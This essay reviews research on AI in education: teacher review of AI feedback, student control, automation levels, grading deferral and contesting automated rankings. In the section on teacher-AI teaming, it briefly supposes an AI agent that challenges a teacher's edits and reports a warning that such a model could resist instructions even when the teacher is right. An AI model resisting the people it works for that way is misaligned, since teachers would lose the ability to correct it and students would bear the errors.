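Trials of AI feedback that no teacher reviewed have given mixed results. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) reports an online experiment in which participants learned as much from AI feedback as from feedback written by educators, and found the AI feedback clearer and more motivating. The educators' feedback was fixed in advance while the AI responded to each participant, so the experiment didn't compare AI with a teacher who reads the student's answer. *Generative AI offers more,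 but students revise less* compared a teacher's comments with AI comments from two prompts, in a randomised experiment with 70 graduate students writing essays. The AI gave more feedback, but students used it less in their revisions.

Comparing these results with the FeedbackWriter trial can't show that human review makes the difference, because the studies differ in too many other ways, including the students, the subjects, the AI models and what each trial measured. The FeedbackWriter paper cites two studies in which human and AI tutoring together worked better in school maths than AI tutoring alone, but a human tutor can contribute much more than corrections.

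Giving teachers access to AI can also make their teaching worse. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers at a chain of Turkish schools an AI assistant while others taught as usual. The trial covered 14 schools and the assistant was based on GPT-4o, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*. When teachers had the assistant, students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and they rated their courses as less enjoyable, interesting and important. Average academic performance didn't change, but both performance and confidence fell among students of lower-performing teachers.

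Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the trial lasted 10 weeks in spring 2025, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. External exams measured achievement, so the result doesn't depend on how teachers graded. "Lower-performing" teachers were those whose students had lower marks before the trial, which is a crude way to identify weak teaching. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of this assistant rather than of AI in general.

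Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised the AI's output, while weaker ones used it as it was. If so, this would be the best evidence yet that correction helps students. But the researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they don't know who revised what. Teachers also used the assistant mainly for lecture notes, assignments and exams, not for comments on students' work. A teacher who notices a dull worksheet might still miss a wrong comment, or vice versa.

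Sungu and colleagues also describe the result as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on another's behalf but doesn't bear all the consequences. A teacher who uses a worksheet without revising it saves time, but her students have to learn from it. On average, the teachers in the trial didn't change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning, so the harm to students may not have been obvious to them.

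### What makes correction more likely?

The most plausible aid is for teachers to judge the work before they see the AI's feedback. FeedbackWriter's assistants said in interviews that they did this, and that they reread the essay when they disagreed with the AI. Tutoria's teachers had to mark an answer before they got a draft. A teacher who has already decided that the paragraph on reparations is adequate will notice if the AI marks it as missing. But no study has tested this step on its own, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

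Making comments quick to check also helps. FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences behind each judgement, and CoGrader quotes them. Detailed marking schemes help by preventing errors. Assistants reversed an average of 4.7 judgements per first draft on the first essay, but only 0.7 on the second. The researchers credit a clearer marking scheme, which they had refined with the instructors. Fewer corrections therefore don't necessarily mean that assistants are checking less carefully.

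An explanation of the AI's reasoning is less certain to help. In *The impact of explainable AI on teachers' trust and acceptance*, a study of 41 chemistry teachers, those who found the explanations easier to understand also trusted and accepted the AI's recommendations more. That is useful if the recommendations are right, but a clear explanation could also make a wrong one more convincing. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a registered experiment that should distinguish these effects by giving teachers either no suggested grade, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a short rationale. Some of the suggestions are wrong. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a planned test of whether trained AI guidance reduces grading errors. Neither registration reports results.

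Another option is to make the AI stricter than necessary. FeedbackWriter's assistants preferred this because they found a wrong criticism easier to notice than a missed problem.

This seems to conflict with the Greek experiment, where the AI label weakened teachers' corrections only when the score was too harsh. But even under the AI label, teachers ended up closer to the fair score when the original score was too harsh (1.6 marks away) than when it was too generous (1.8 marks away). The tasks also differed. An assistant told by the AI that an item is missing can look for it in the essay, while a teacher given only a score of 5 out of 10 has less to check. Strictness is therefore probably safer in comments than in overall scores, as long as somebody checks the comments before students read them.

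Reviewing AI feedback still takes time with any of these aids. Assistants using FeedbackWriter spent as long on each essay as they did without AI, though they gave more feedback in that time.

The larger limitation is that these studies mostly test errors a reviewer can see. The Greek teachers had a list of every right and wrong answer, and teachers using Tutoria could compare the draft feedback with the student's words. FeedbackWriter comes closest to testing omissions, because assistants can use its marking scheme to see what to look for even where the AI makes no criticism. The AI also made the assistants' own feedback more complete. Several who worked without it realised, when they graded the final drafts, that they had missed mistakes in the first drafts.

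But a marking scheme covers only the omissions that somebody anticipated. The history teacher would have to notice that no comment mentions how little the nineteenth student understands, and that she is too low on the list of 28. None of these studies asked teachers to correct a ranking. Researchers could test this more directly by removing an important comment from an otherwise good set, or moving a struggling student down a list, and recording how many teachers notice.

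## How much control do students want, and does it help them learn?

The history students can ignore a comment on their drafts, but they can't stop the tool from ranking them. *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do* (Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima) distinguishes four areas where either a student or an AI tool may have more control.

| Area | More student control | More AI control |
|---|---|---|
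| Content | A student chooses to work on problems she has already practised | The tool assigns her a hard problem based on its estimate of her skills |
| Help | She asks for a hint when she wants one | The tool steps in after several wrong answers in a row |
| Data | She decides not to share her learning data with her teacher | The tool sends the data to her teacher without telling her |
| Partners | She picks the people she works with | The tool forms groups based on students' performance |

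A student can have a lot of control in one area and none in another. For example, she might choose all her own exercises while the software reports every mistake to her teacher.

### What students and teachers in Germany wanted

Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, interviewed 16 school students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany about these four areas. Each participant saw two storyboards per area, one in which the student had full control and one in which the AI did. Participants guessed what would happen next, then saw a good ending and a bad one. In one storyboard, the AI assigns the student to a group. The group works well together in the good ending. In the bad one, the student asks for a different group, but the teacher can't change the assignment.

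The researchers sorted the comments into 438 themes, then paired students' themes with teachers' themes on the same topic. They found 55 pairs, some in agreement and some opposed.

Both groups wanted people to have more control than the AI. They expected it to misjudge what students could do and to miss friendships and moods. A 14-year-old worried that a typing slip would make the software choose the wrong next task. A teacher wanted to be able to replace a task that turned out too hard for a child.

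Students said they trusted their teachers more than AI because teachers know them better, but many teachers feared that students would trust AI more. One teacher thought students might prefer groups chosen by AI because they suspect teachers of using groups to separate troublemakers. Nagashima and colleagues worry that teachers who wrongly believe students prefer AI may offer less of the help that students want.

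However, there was no known connection between the teachers and students in the study, so a teacher with this fear could be right about her own class. The two groups also answered different questions. Teachers predicted students' behavior, while students described their own attitudes. A student who sincerely says she trusts her teacher more might still follow the software when it answers first.

Vincoli and colleagues' paper breaks down the students' views by area. It almost certainly uses the same interviews, since the students' ages, school years and number of coded statements all match, so it isn't independent confirmation. Students most wanted control over their data, and one said, "[The data] is what I am". They were most willing to give up control over content, because they expected many students to pick easy tasks. They disagreed about help, with some liking the idea of a personal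 AI tutor and others thinking only a person could see whether they had understood.

The two papers give different impressions of how far students would let AI choose their work. Nagashima and colleagues emphasise students' doubts that AI can judge how hard a task should be, while Vincoli and colleagues emphasise students' confidence that it can adapt tasks to them. Each paper quotes students who support its reading, so the interviews don't resolve the difference.

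Teachers and students also disagreed about who should control students' data. Students were willing to share it with their own teacher, but not with parents or classmates, and wanted to know who would see what. Teachers were reluctant to let students decide. One expected students, especially low-performing ones, to withhold their data, which would leave gaps where the teacher most needed information. Another thought it might be kinder not to tell students that the software would alert their teacher, so that they could work under less pressure. The history students already aren't told about such alerts, although this wasn't done to help them.

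A small interview study like this can reveal reasons that designers hadn't thought of and show that some teachers and students see the same situation differently, but it can't show how common each view is among students in Germany or elsewhere. German schools rarely used such systems at the time, so participants were mostly imagining them. The comparison also leaves out themes that only students raised, because the matching discarded them.

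### What university students feared

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025) asked university students and recent graduates in China and Australia to finish stories about future classrooms where AI tracks students' faces and emotions and alerts the teacher when someone needs help. They analysed 65 stories.

Many stories were about missing context. In one, a student is tired from a late shift, and the system reports that he looks bored. Participants generally wanted the teacher to have the final say so she could correct such mistakes.

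But some doubted that a final say would be enough. One participant said that seeing an AI prediction before getting to know a student was like a "verdict before trial". In another story, a professor who has already decided not to raise a mark uses the AI's report to justify his decision. The Greek experiment with planted grading errors gives the first fear some support, since teachers corrected harsh scores less when they thought the scores came from an AI.

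Students in the stories also find unofficial ways to take control. One pretends to understand so that the cameras won't record his difficulty, and another exaggerates his difficulty so that the teacher will come over. Either tactic would make a ranking less accurate. A student who could ask for the teacher's time would have less reason to pretend.

Han and colleagues treat the stories as possibilities, not predictions. Tracking faces is also much more intrusive than commenting on essays, so students may react less strongly to a tool like the history teacher's.

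### How a teacher presents the tool

A teacher can influence how much authority students give a tool. In *The Role of Teacher Framing in Shaping Student Agency*, Kim, Ha and colleagues studied a science teacher in the midwestern United States whose 100 eighth-grade students wrote essays about designing a roller coaster. An AI tool called PyrEval checked each essay for six ideas, such as the idea that a higher first drop gives the car more potential energy. It displayed a green check mark for each idea it detected and a question mark for each one it didn't.

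The teacher had used PyrEval in earlier years and told her students that its check marks were wrong more often than its question marks. A wrong check mark hides an error, so she was effectively telling them where the feedback was likely to be incomplete. She therefore advised them to start with the question marks but also reread the passages that had earned check marks. She also told them to improve what they had written instead of adding a sentence for every missing idea.

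The students readily disagreed with PyrEval. One preferred a sample essay to another that had received three check marks. Kim and colleagues credit the teacher's framing for this, but they did not compare the class with one whose teacher presented the tool differently, and they analysed only five videos totalling less than three hours. PyrEval also displayed its own accuracy for each idea, which could have encouraged doubt whatever the teacher said. It is also easier to criticise a stranger's essay than to question a check mark on one's own.

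### Agency and choice

The PyrEval students had few choices. Their teacher set the topic, the tool and the timetable. But they could judge the feedback and decide how to revise, which gave them some agency.

Borchers and colleagues distinguish agency from choice, drawing on the learning researcher Garvin Brod's article *Agency does not equal choice* (2026). A student offered ten exercises has plenty of choice, but little agency if she can't tell which one she needs. *The Autonomy We Miss* similarly argues that researchers often reduce students' autonomy to a choice of tasks and overlook other forms, such as setting goals or deciding how to assess their work.

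Students may also not use the choice they are given. In *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments*, Xie, Nelson and colleagues (2020) describe a maths game that let students play its mini-games in any order. Most followed a dotted line on the map, although its order was fairly arbitrary, and they learned no more than students who had less choice.

### Does more choice improve learning?

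Xie and colleagues ran an experiment with 79 adults, nearly all new to Python programming. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three versions of a learning site called Codeitz for a week. Two versions showed a map of all the concepts and let people choose any lesson or exercise. One of these also recommended exercises and estimated the learner's skills. In the third version, the software chose the next exercise, though people could reread lessons and return to earlier exercises.

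| Version | People | Median exercises completed (out of 43) | Median test score (out of 39.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 23 | 43 | 23.0 |
| Free choice with recommendations | 25 | 43 | 23.5 |
| Software chooses | 31 | 29 | 21.8 |

People with free choice completed about 50% more exercises, but test scores did not differ detectably. After adjusting for confidence and earlier programming courses, people whose exercises the software chose scored 0.7 points higher than those with free choice and no recommendations. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −4.4 to 5.8 points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

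The difference in exercises completed is much clearer, but choice may not be the only cause. The third version also lacked the map, and some people complained that they couldn't see how much was left. Seeing the whole course may have motivated the other two groups as much as having a choice did.

The extra exercises didn't lead to better scores, and Xie and colleagues suggest this was because deciding what to do next was a burden. One low scorer with free choice kept getting lost in exercises that relied on lessons she had skipped, and would have preferred to be given the next lesson. But some high scorers used their freedom well, trying an exercise first and going back to the lesson only if they got stuck. These comments make the explanation plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much effort choosing took.

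The guidance was also imperfect. The software began with no evidence about each learner, and people complained that its recommendations jumped around or required concepts they hadn't learned. The experiment therefore compared free choice with guidance based on incomplete evidence. Better guidance might have raised scores, although schools will often have to use tools with the same problem.

Other experiments don't show a consistent benefit from choice either. In *The agency effect* (2020), Taub, Sawyer and colleagues studied Crystal Island, a learning game. According to Xie and colleagues' summary of experiments with this game, students learned more but also guessed more when the game limited their actions.

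More recent trials have not isolated the effect of control. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which students taught by an AI agent felt more in control and learned more than those taught by a person. But replacing the teacher changes many things besides control, such as how long students spend on the material. The researchers also created their own scale for perceived control because no existing one suited both kinds of teaching.

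In *Engaging students with statistics through choice of real data context on homework* (2026), students could choose the subject of the data in their homework. The researchers assigned this option to whole sections of one professor's course, so differences between the sections could have affected the results. One student was annoyed when the choice moved to the other section. Withdrawing a choice after a few weeks may therefore have a downside, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the annoyance affected the student's work.

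Engagement is a poor substitute for measuring learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found better learning without any detectable change in engagement or satisfaction, the opposite of the pattern in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The trial did not test how much control students had. But a school that judged the two interventions by student activity alone would have preferred Codeitz with free choice, which had no detectable effect on learning.

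These experiments also mostly test control over content, which the German students were most willing to give up. None of them tests whether students learn more when they control their data, which mattered most to the German students.

### The case for letting students decide

Students know things about themselves that no tool records. The tired student in Han and colleagues' study knows about his late shift, and the nineteenth student in the history class knows that she hasn't been able to follow the course for weeks.

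Students also need practice to develop judgement. Borchers and colleagues warn that students who rely heavily on capable AI may let it plan and check their work, and so get fewer chances to learn to do this themselves. They acknowledge that the evidence is still limited. The harm could be gradual, with students completing every task while becoming less able to manage without the tool. A programming test after one week, like Xie and colleagues', wouldn't detect harm that gradual.

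Schools could try to teach this judgement directly, but doing so may not produce quick gains. *SRLAgent* (2025) tested an AI learning tool with and without features that help students plan and monitor their work. Students with these features improved by 1.69 points on average, and students without them by 2.53, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper reports identical test results for learning and engagement, which looks like a copying error, but the published averages and spreads don't suggest a reliable difference in either. With only 30 students across the two groups, the study was too small to rule out an immediate benefit.

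### The case for guidance

Novices may choose badly because they don't yet know what they need to learn. In Nagashima and colleagues' interviews, a 12-year-old expected many students to pick the easier option to get more free time. A teacher feared that students would keep practising what they could already do, because getting answers right is pleasant. These are predictions, not observations of what students chose. But an easy task can be a sensible choice for a student having a bad day.

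Whether a student should decide depends partly on what she needs to know to decide well. She only has to notice that she is stuck before asking for help, but she can't choose the right content without recognising what she hasn't understood. The nineteenth student might therefore be bad at choosing her next topic and still be right that she needs one of Monday's conversations.

The school could let students request one privately. A 12-year-old in the German study feared that classmates would think she was stupid if she asked for help in front of them, and both students and teachers thought digital requests could help shy students. However, one teacher found the idea artificial. Requests also wouldn't help a student who doesn't realise she is confused, so they should supplement the teacher's own checks.

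### How age and stakes change the answer

Nagashima and colleagues partly attribute students' preference for easy and comfortable options to their age, because the skills needed to plan and monitor learning are still developing in adolescence. They recommend that teachers guide school students as they take part in decisions about AI, perhaps by discussing one feature at first and returning to the subject during the year.

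Younger students probably need more guidance, but this study doesn't show how much. It didn't compare age groups, and the differences between students and teachers may come from their roles, since a teacher is responsible for the whole class. Xie and colleagues' participants were all adults, and some still struggled to choose. Being new to a subject can make choices difficult at any age.

Brod, Kucirkova and three co-authors propose in *Agency in educational technology* (2023) that software should adapt the amount of choice to each child. This could avoid treating all 12-year-olds alike. But the software would then also control how much a child may decide, and it could wrongly restrict a capable student based on incomplete evidence.

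How much control students should have also depends on the stakes. Even young students can reasonably choose their own practice exercises, because a poor choice may waste half an hour and they can learn from it. Choosing a path that rules out later courses is much harder to undo. A student needs more guidance with that choice, but her goals, her circumstances and the tool's mistakes also matter more. Higher stakes are therefore a reason for the student and her teacher to decide together, not to give the tool more control. One of Han and colleagues' participants would never let AI decide a final grade or remove someone from a course.

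Privacy is different because a student can know what would embarrass her even if she plans her learning poorly. A 12-year-old who always picks the easiest exercises still has a good reason to hide her mistakes from her classmates.

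## Which decisions should a tool make, and which should it hand to a person?

Suppose the history teacher's school hires a tutor who can see four of her 28 students each week. The school could let the tool fill all four slots from its ranking, or leave the choice to the teacher. It could also use deferral, in which the tool decides the clear cases and hands the uncertain ones to her.

### Four answers

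Many people would always give the teacher the final say. She knows things the records leave out, and a student who thinks a decision was unfair knows whom to ask. Participants in Han and colleagues' study of future classrooms generally took this view. The Teacher Task Force (2025), an international body linked to UNESCO, takes a similar view, urging policymakers to put teachers at the centre of AI integration.

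However, giving a person the final say doesn't guarantee that errors get corrected, as the experiment with Greek teachers showed, and checking takes time. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues point out that automating some tasks without oversight could increase human agency, for instance if teachers spent the time they saved helping students use their feedback.

Others would let the tool decide routine cases and hand the rest to a teacher. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) and *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) propose this for grading. Their best argument is that a teacher who checks everything spends most of her time on work the tool got right, and she could catch more errors by focusing on the cases where the tool is least reliable. This argument is strongest where teachers are scarce. Mutlu Cukurova, a professor at University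 College London, cites an estimate in the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that the world needs 44 million more school teachers by 2030. But the approach works only if the tool can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Cukurova is most interested in a third arrangement, in which teacher and tool negotiate. In his slides for *A Conceptual Framework for Teacher-AI Teaming in Education*, he describes its most advanced form as one where "neither agent has unilateral authority". The case for negotiation is that teachers also make mistakes, and a tool that simply adapts to their edits would learn to overlook the same students they do. If the history teacher takes a quiet student off the tutoring list because he seems fine in class, the software could show her that he has left three exercises unfinished. She would then have to defend her choice or change it.

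It is unclear what should happen if they still disagree when the tutor arrives. Whoever can end the negotiation has the final say. There is also little evidence that such partnerships work well. Cukurova's OECD chapter cites a review of 106 experiments from many fields, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone in 58% of cases. Choosing students for tutoring is a decision, and the combinations did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

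In a more modest version, people negotiate with each other over how much authority to give the tool. Participants in Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues' workshop suggested restricting a tool at first and expanding its role as teachers and students gain skill.

Finally, some people think schools should never automate certain decisions. Poudyal's framework forbids leaving final grades, disciplinary judgements or high-stakes feedback to AI alone. Inge Molenaar, a professor at Radboud University, writes in *Personalisation of learning* (2021), a chapter of an earlier OECD report, that full automation may never be appropriate in education or medicine. On this view, a student facing exclusion is owed a decision by someone who can listen to her and answer for the result, however accurate the tool is on average. A fixed rule is also easier to keep under pressure to cut costs, because a school that decides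 case by case can give up human judgement in small steps that each seem reasonable.

A ban on automating the final decision doesn't cover the steps before it. A school could require the teacher to choose the four students herself and still show her only the six names a tool ranked highest.

### Levels of automation and teaming

The car industry uses a six-level scale to describe how far a vehicle drives itself. Molenaar adapted it to describe how control over learning passes from teacher to technology. The last column applies her version to the tutoring slots.

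| Level | Who is in control | Tutoring slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher only | The teacher | She chooses from memory and her own notes |
| 1. Teacher assistance | The teacher, with information from the software | A dashboard shows who is behind, and she chooses |
| 2. Partial automation | The software controls specific tasks, and the teacher monitors all of them | The software fills one slot by a rule she has approved |
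| 3. Conditional automation | The software controls more tasks and alerts the teacher when she needs to step in | The software fills all four slots but alerts her to unclear cases |
| 4. High automation | The software controls a whole subject area, usually without monitoring | The software fills the slots all term and contacts her only in exceptional cases |
| 5. Full automation | The software controls learning in every area | No teacher takes part |

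The scale shows that a school can automate part of a decision. Level 3, the closest to deferral, requires the software to detect the conditions in which it works well. In Molenaar's example, a maths program chooses problems and gives feedback on each step, but notifies the teacher when a student progresses more slowly than expected.

However, the levels describe who formally controls a decision, not how much the tool influences it. The history teacher's list is at level 1 because it only gives her information. But if she always sends the first four students on it to the tutor, the result is the same as if the software had booked them.

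Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, criticise Molenaar's scale for a different reason. They argue that it only divides up tasks, so it can't show whether using the tool makes a teacher better or worse at her job. Their framework has five levels of "teaming", based on what information passes between teacher and AI.

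Cukurova's OECD chapter illustrates the levels with a system that analyses students' group work. At the transactional level, the teacher supplies data and the system sorts students into high, medium and low skill at solving problems together. At the situational level, a dashboard shows her how each group is doing, and she decides whether to step in. At the operational level, she sets goals for the system, such as prompting any student who has been silent for a certain number of minutes. At the praxical level, she edits the system's recommendations and it adapts to her edits. At the synergistic level, another AI agent also challenges her edits, using past data and research on learning.

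Cukurova and colleagues looked for these levels in studies of AI tools for teachers. Of the roughly 40 studies that involved generative AI, 67% had operational teaming, 23% situational, 14% transactional and 2% praxical. The figures total more than 100%, presumably because some tools fit several levels. None had synergistic teaming. One reason may be that developers train language models to match people's preferences, which could make the models less likely to disagree with a teacher. Cukurova and colleagues also warn that a model able to resist a teacher's instructions could do so even when the teacher is right.

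The best evidence offered for praxical teaming is a study by Liu and Liang, in which AI assistance cut grading time by 44% and raised accuracy by 6%. But the study didn't measure whether the graders' own skills improved, which is what the framework is supposed to be about.

Cukurova stresses that a higher level is not always better. A teacher who needs a worksheet translated has no reason to debate it with the software. The school can therefore use the levels to describe an arrangement for the tutoring slots, but not to choose one.

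### Who decides about a tutoring slot?

The Agency Allocation Framework from Borchers and colleagues has five steps and applies to one decision at a time. The first step is to specify the decision, which here is which four students see the tutor this week. That question is narrower than who needs help, and it leaves out options the software doesn't display, such as having two students share a slot.

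Next, the school identifies who takes part and what authority they have. The vendor, the school and the teacher have much the same authority as they had over Monday's conversations, except that the school also set the number of slots. A student may be able to turn down a slot, but she can't request one unless the school gives her a way to.

The third step is to describe how the software presents the options. If the top four names are already ticked, the teacher can accept them with one click, but changing them takes more work. An unordered list of ten names, with a reason beside each, would give her the same formal authority but leave much more of the choice to her.

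Fourth, the school states what evidence the decision uses, what has not been observed and who is accountable for mistakes. The software has drafts and login times, but no record of who is ill or already has a tutor at home. A student who hasn't logged in for a week may have given up or finished early, so under the framework the school also lists each plausible interpretation and a way to test it.

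The last step is to choose the period over which to judge the results. If the choice is wrong in a single week, a student misses one session, which the school can make up the following week. But over a twelve-week term, the same four students could take all 48 slots. A school that checked only whether each week's choice was reasonable might never notice that the nineteenth student had had no tutoring.

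Borchers and colleagues want researchers to write down their answers in advance, and a school could do the same before it enables a ranking. The framework is neutral on how much to automate, so it can show that the vendor has most of the influence without implying that this is wrong.

Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues' workshop report sets a standard with its four conditions for meaningful human control. One is that AI should be limited in morally sensitive areas, so the school might let the tool suggest students for tutoring but forbid using the same scores in disciplinary cases. Another is that the teacher and the software should have compatible representations of the task. They would not if she wanted to help the students who would gain most from tutoring while the software ranked students by predicted grade, which is only a proxy for how much they would gain.

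The teacher's responsibility must match her actual control, as with Monday's list. She could clearly link the AI's output to a human decision by noting that she replaced the third name and why. Ticking a box every week without reading the list would not provide that link.

One teacher probably can't meet these conditions alone. The workshop's participants agreed that good oversight takes pedagogical, technical, subject and practical expertise. A teacher can judge whether a student needs a tutor, but someone else may have to find out what the software measures.

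### When is a review worth the time?

Even a teacher with real control has to decide which cases to check. A simple rule compares the cost of checking with the cost of the errors it prevents. Let p be the chance that the tool is right, E the cost of an error, k the share of errors the reviewer catches and C the cost of a review. Without review, errors cost an average of (1 − p)E per case. Review prevents a share k of that, so it pays when:

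k(1 − p)E > C

Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, an error wastes 30 minutes, and a review takes 2 minutes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Time saved per review | Time spent per review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (k = 1) | 1 × 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

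By the same rule, review is worthwhile when p is below 1 − C/(kE). This threshold is about 93% for a reviewer who catches every error and 87% for one who catches half. The tool should therefore decide more cases alone when the reviewer is less careful, which seems backwards. A school with a less careful reviewer would often do better to raise k, the share of errors the reviewer catches, for instance by showing the evidence next to each suggestion.

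The answer also depends on whose losses the school counts. If a wrong choice leaves a student without help for the rest of the term, the school might put E at 300 minutes. Review would then save 15 minutes even if the teacher caught only half of the errors. But the teacher spends the two minutes on review, while most of the harm from an error falls on the student, so a school that counts only staff time will review too little.

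The rule assumes that a reviewer never makes things worse, but she might replace a good suggestion with a bad one. If she does this to a share h of the tool's correct outputs, and each mistake also wastes 30 minutes, review by someone who catches every error saves 3 − 27h minutes. Review stops being worthwhile once she spoils more than about one correct output in 27.

People who think schools should never automate a decision can reject this calculation entirely, because they don't think a fair hearing should be measured in minutes. The law may also require human oversight whether or not it saves time.

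### How well does deferral work in grading?

To apply the rule, a tool needs an estimate of p for each case. Automated graders use a confidence score and hand a person any answer for which that score is below a threshold. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier systems that set the threshold using answers people had already graded.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 80% of grades given with 80% confidence are correct. Raikote and colleagues calibrate a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, using temperature scaling. The model has a score for each possible grade, and the software divides these scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not which grade is most likely. With two possible grades, for example, a temperature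 of 2 turns 90% confidence into 75%.

The best temperature varied between subjects. The model was overconfident on engineering and school science answers but underconfident on exams from a data mining course, so a school couldn't safely copy a temperature from elsewhere.

After calibration, the system keeps the grades above the threshold and sends the other answers to a teacher, whose corrections become training data for the next round. Raikote and colleagues measure quality by quadratic weighted kappa, which scores agreement with human grades and penalises large differences most. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They treat 0.80 as comparable to human graders.

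Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open models on a simpler task, deciding whether an answer met one item in a marking scheme. They calculated how many of these decisions a school could automate if it accepted errors in 10% of them. The table gives their averages for the four larger models, based on the confidence ratings the models gave when prompted.

| Study | Answers | Graded by the tool | Handed to people | Quality of the tool's grades |
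|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raikote and colleagues | Data mining exams | 35.1% | 64.9% | Kappa 0.882 |
| Raikote and colleagues | School science, best round | 36.1% | 63.9% | Kappa 0.764 |
| Raikote and colleagues | Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 9.7% | Kappa 0.672 |
| Raikote and colleagues | Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 55.4% | Kappa 0.840 |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | School science | 31.0% | 69.0% | 90% correct |
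| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Electronics | 16.6% | 83.4% | 90% correct |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Chemistry | 3.8% | 96.2% | 90% correct |

For the tool to grade well, people still had to grade more than half of the answers in every case. This would save a useful amount of time in data mining but almost none in chemistry. Raikote and colleagues claim in their abstract that the tool reaches expert-level quality on 35 to 65% of answers, but only two results in their main table reach 0.80, and neither covers more than 44.6% of the answers.

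Deferral separated better grades from worse ones. On the data mining exams, the grades that the system kept had a kappa of 0.882, while those it rejected would have had 0.535. But this test used only 131 answers, of which the tool graded about 46. Raikote and colleagues also simulated the teacher by using the correct grades as her corrections, which assumes that k is 1. Real teachers would probably miss some errors, and the system would then learn from their mistakes.

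Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that asking a model for its confidence is a practical way to find reliable grades. The larger models were right about 73 to 78% of the time, yet across all seven models, 86% of the confidence scores from the two methods that give continuous scores were above 0.8. A school that sent only answers scored below 0.8 to a person would review few answers and miss many errors. The AUC of the larger models' self-reported confidence was between 0.61 and 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Asking a model the same question five times and counting how often its answers matched took more computation and gave worse calibration than asking for its confidence.

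These are open models that a university can run on its own computers. Stronger models or better confidence scores might improve the results. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a more general study of automation, tested a score from a dedicated component instead of asking the model how confident it was. Accepting every answer gave 81% accuracy, while accepting only answers that scored above a threshold gave 95% accuracy on 62% of the workload. Out of 1,000 answers, people would review the remaining 380, which would contain about 159 of the 190 errors.

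A threshold can also miss its accuracy target on new data. In the same study, a simpler method set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2% on data it hadn't seen, so it made nearly twice as many errors as intended. A teacher who rewrites her questions every year should expect similar problems and would need to recheck the threshold on newly graded work.

### Confidence without the missing evidence

In these grading experiments, the evidence for the right grade was in the student's answer. Choosing who gets tutoring is harder because important evidence may be missing.

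Suppose the tool is 95% confident that the nineteenth student doesn't need a slot, because her draft is fluent. By the rule above, even a perfect review would save only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, less than the 2 minutes the review takes, so the tool wouldn't hand over the case. But the draft doesn't show that the student has been lost for weeks. If the tool is right about only 70% of students who write well but say little in class, a perfect review of such a student would save 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes.

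Calibration wouldn't necessarily fix this. The tool could be right about 95% of fluent writers and 70% of quiet ones, but if it has no record of who is quiet, it will give both groups the same confidence score.

Handing her case to the teacher may not help either. If the teacher spends two minutes rereading the draft, she has the same evidence as the software, and k could be close to 0. The teacher might learn more by asking the student how the course is going. If that takes 5 minutes and reveals 80% of such problems, it saves 0.8 × 0.3 × 30 = 7.2 minutes, so it is better than rereading the draft even though it takes longer.

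The school could also refer every student with a missing draft or an unanswered survey to the teacher, however confident the tool is. The teacher could talk to one or two students a week, chosen at random from those the tool is confident about, which would gradually show how often that confidence is misplaced. The nineteenth student has uploaded all her drafts, so a rule about missing data wouldn't find her, but a random check might.

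## What does it take to contest an automated ranking?

A random check would find the nineteenth student only by luck. She can't object to her place on the list herself, because she doesn't know the list exists and the school has given her nobody to object to. The ranking therefore lacks contestability, which is the practical ability of affected people to challenge an automated output and have it changed.

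Schools can easily mistake transparency, explanations and overrides for contestability. Transparency would let the student see the list and how the tool calculates it. With an explanation, she would learn why she is nineteenth, perhaps because her draft was fluent. An override would let the teacher move her up. Even with all three, she might have no way to make anyone reconsider her place. She could contest it without seeing the formula if she could give a person information the tool lacks and get a conversation on Monday as a result.

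*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) also distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse", which means advice on how to get a different result next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was right. A rejected borrower might learn, for example, that paying off another loan would get the next application approved. Recourse would be perverse for a student who wants help and says the tool is wrong about her, because it would amount to advice on how to look as if she were struggling.

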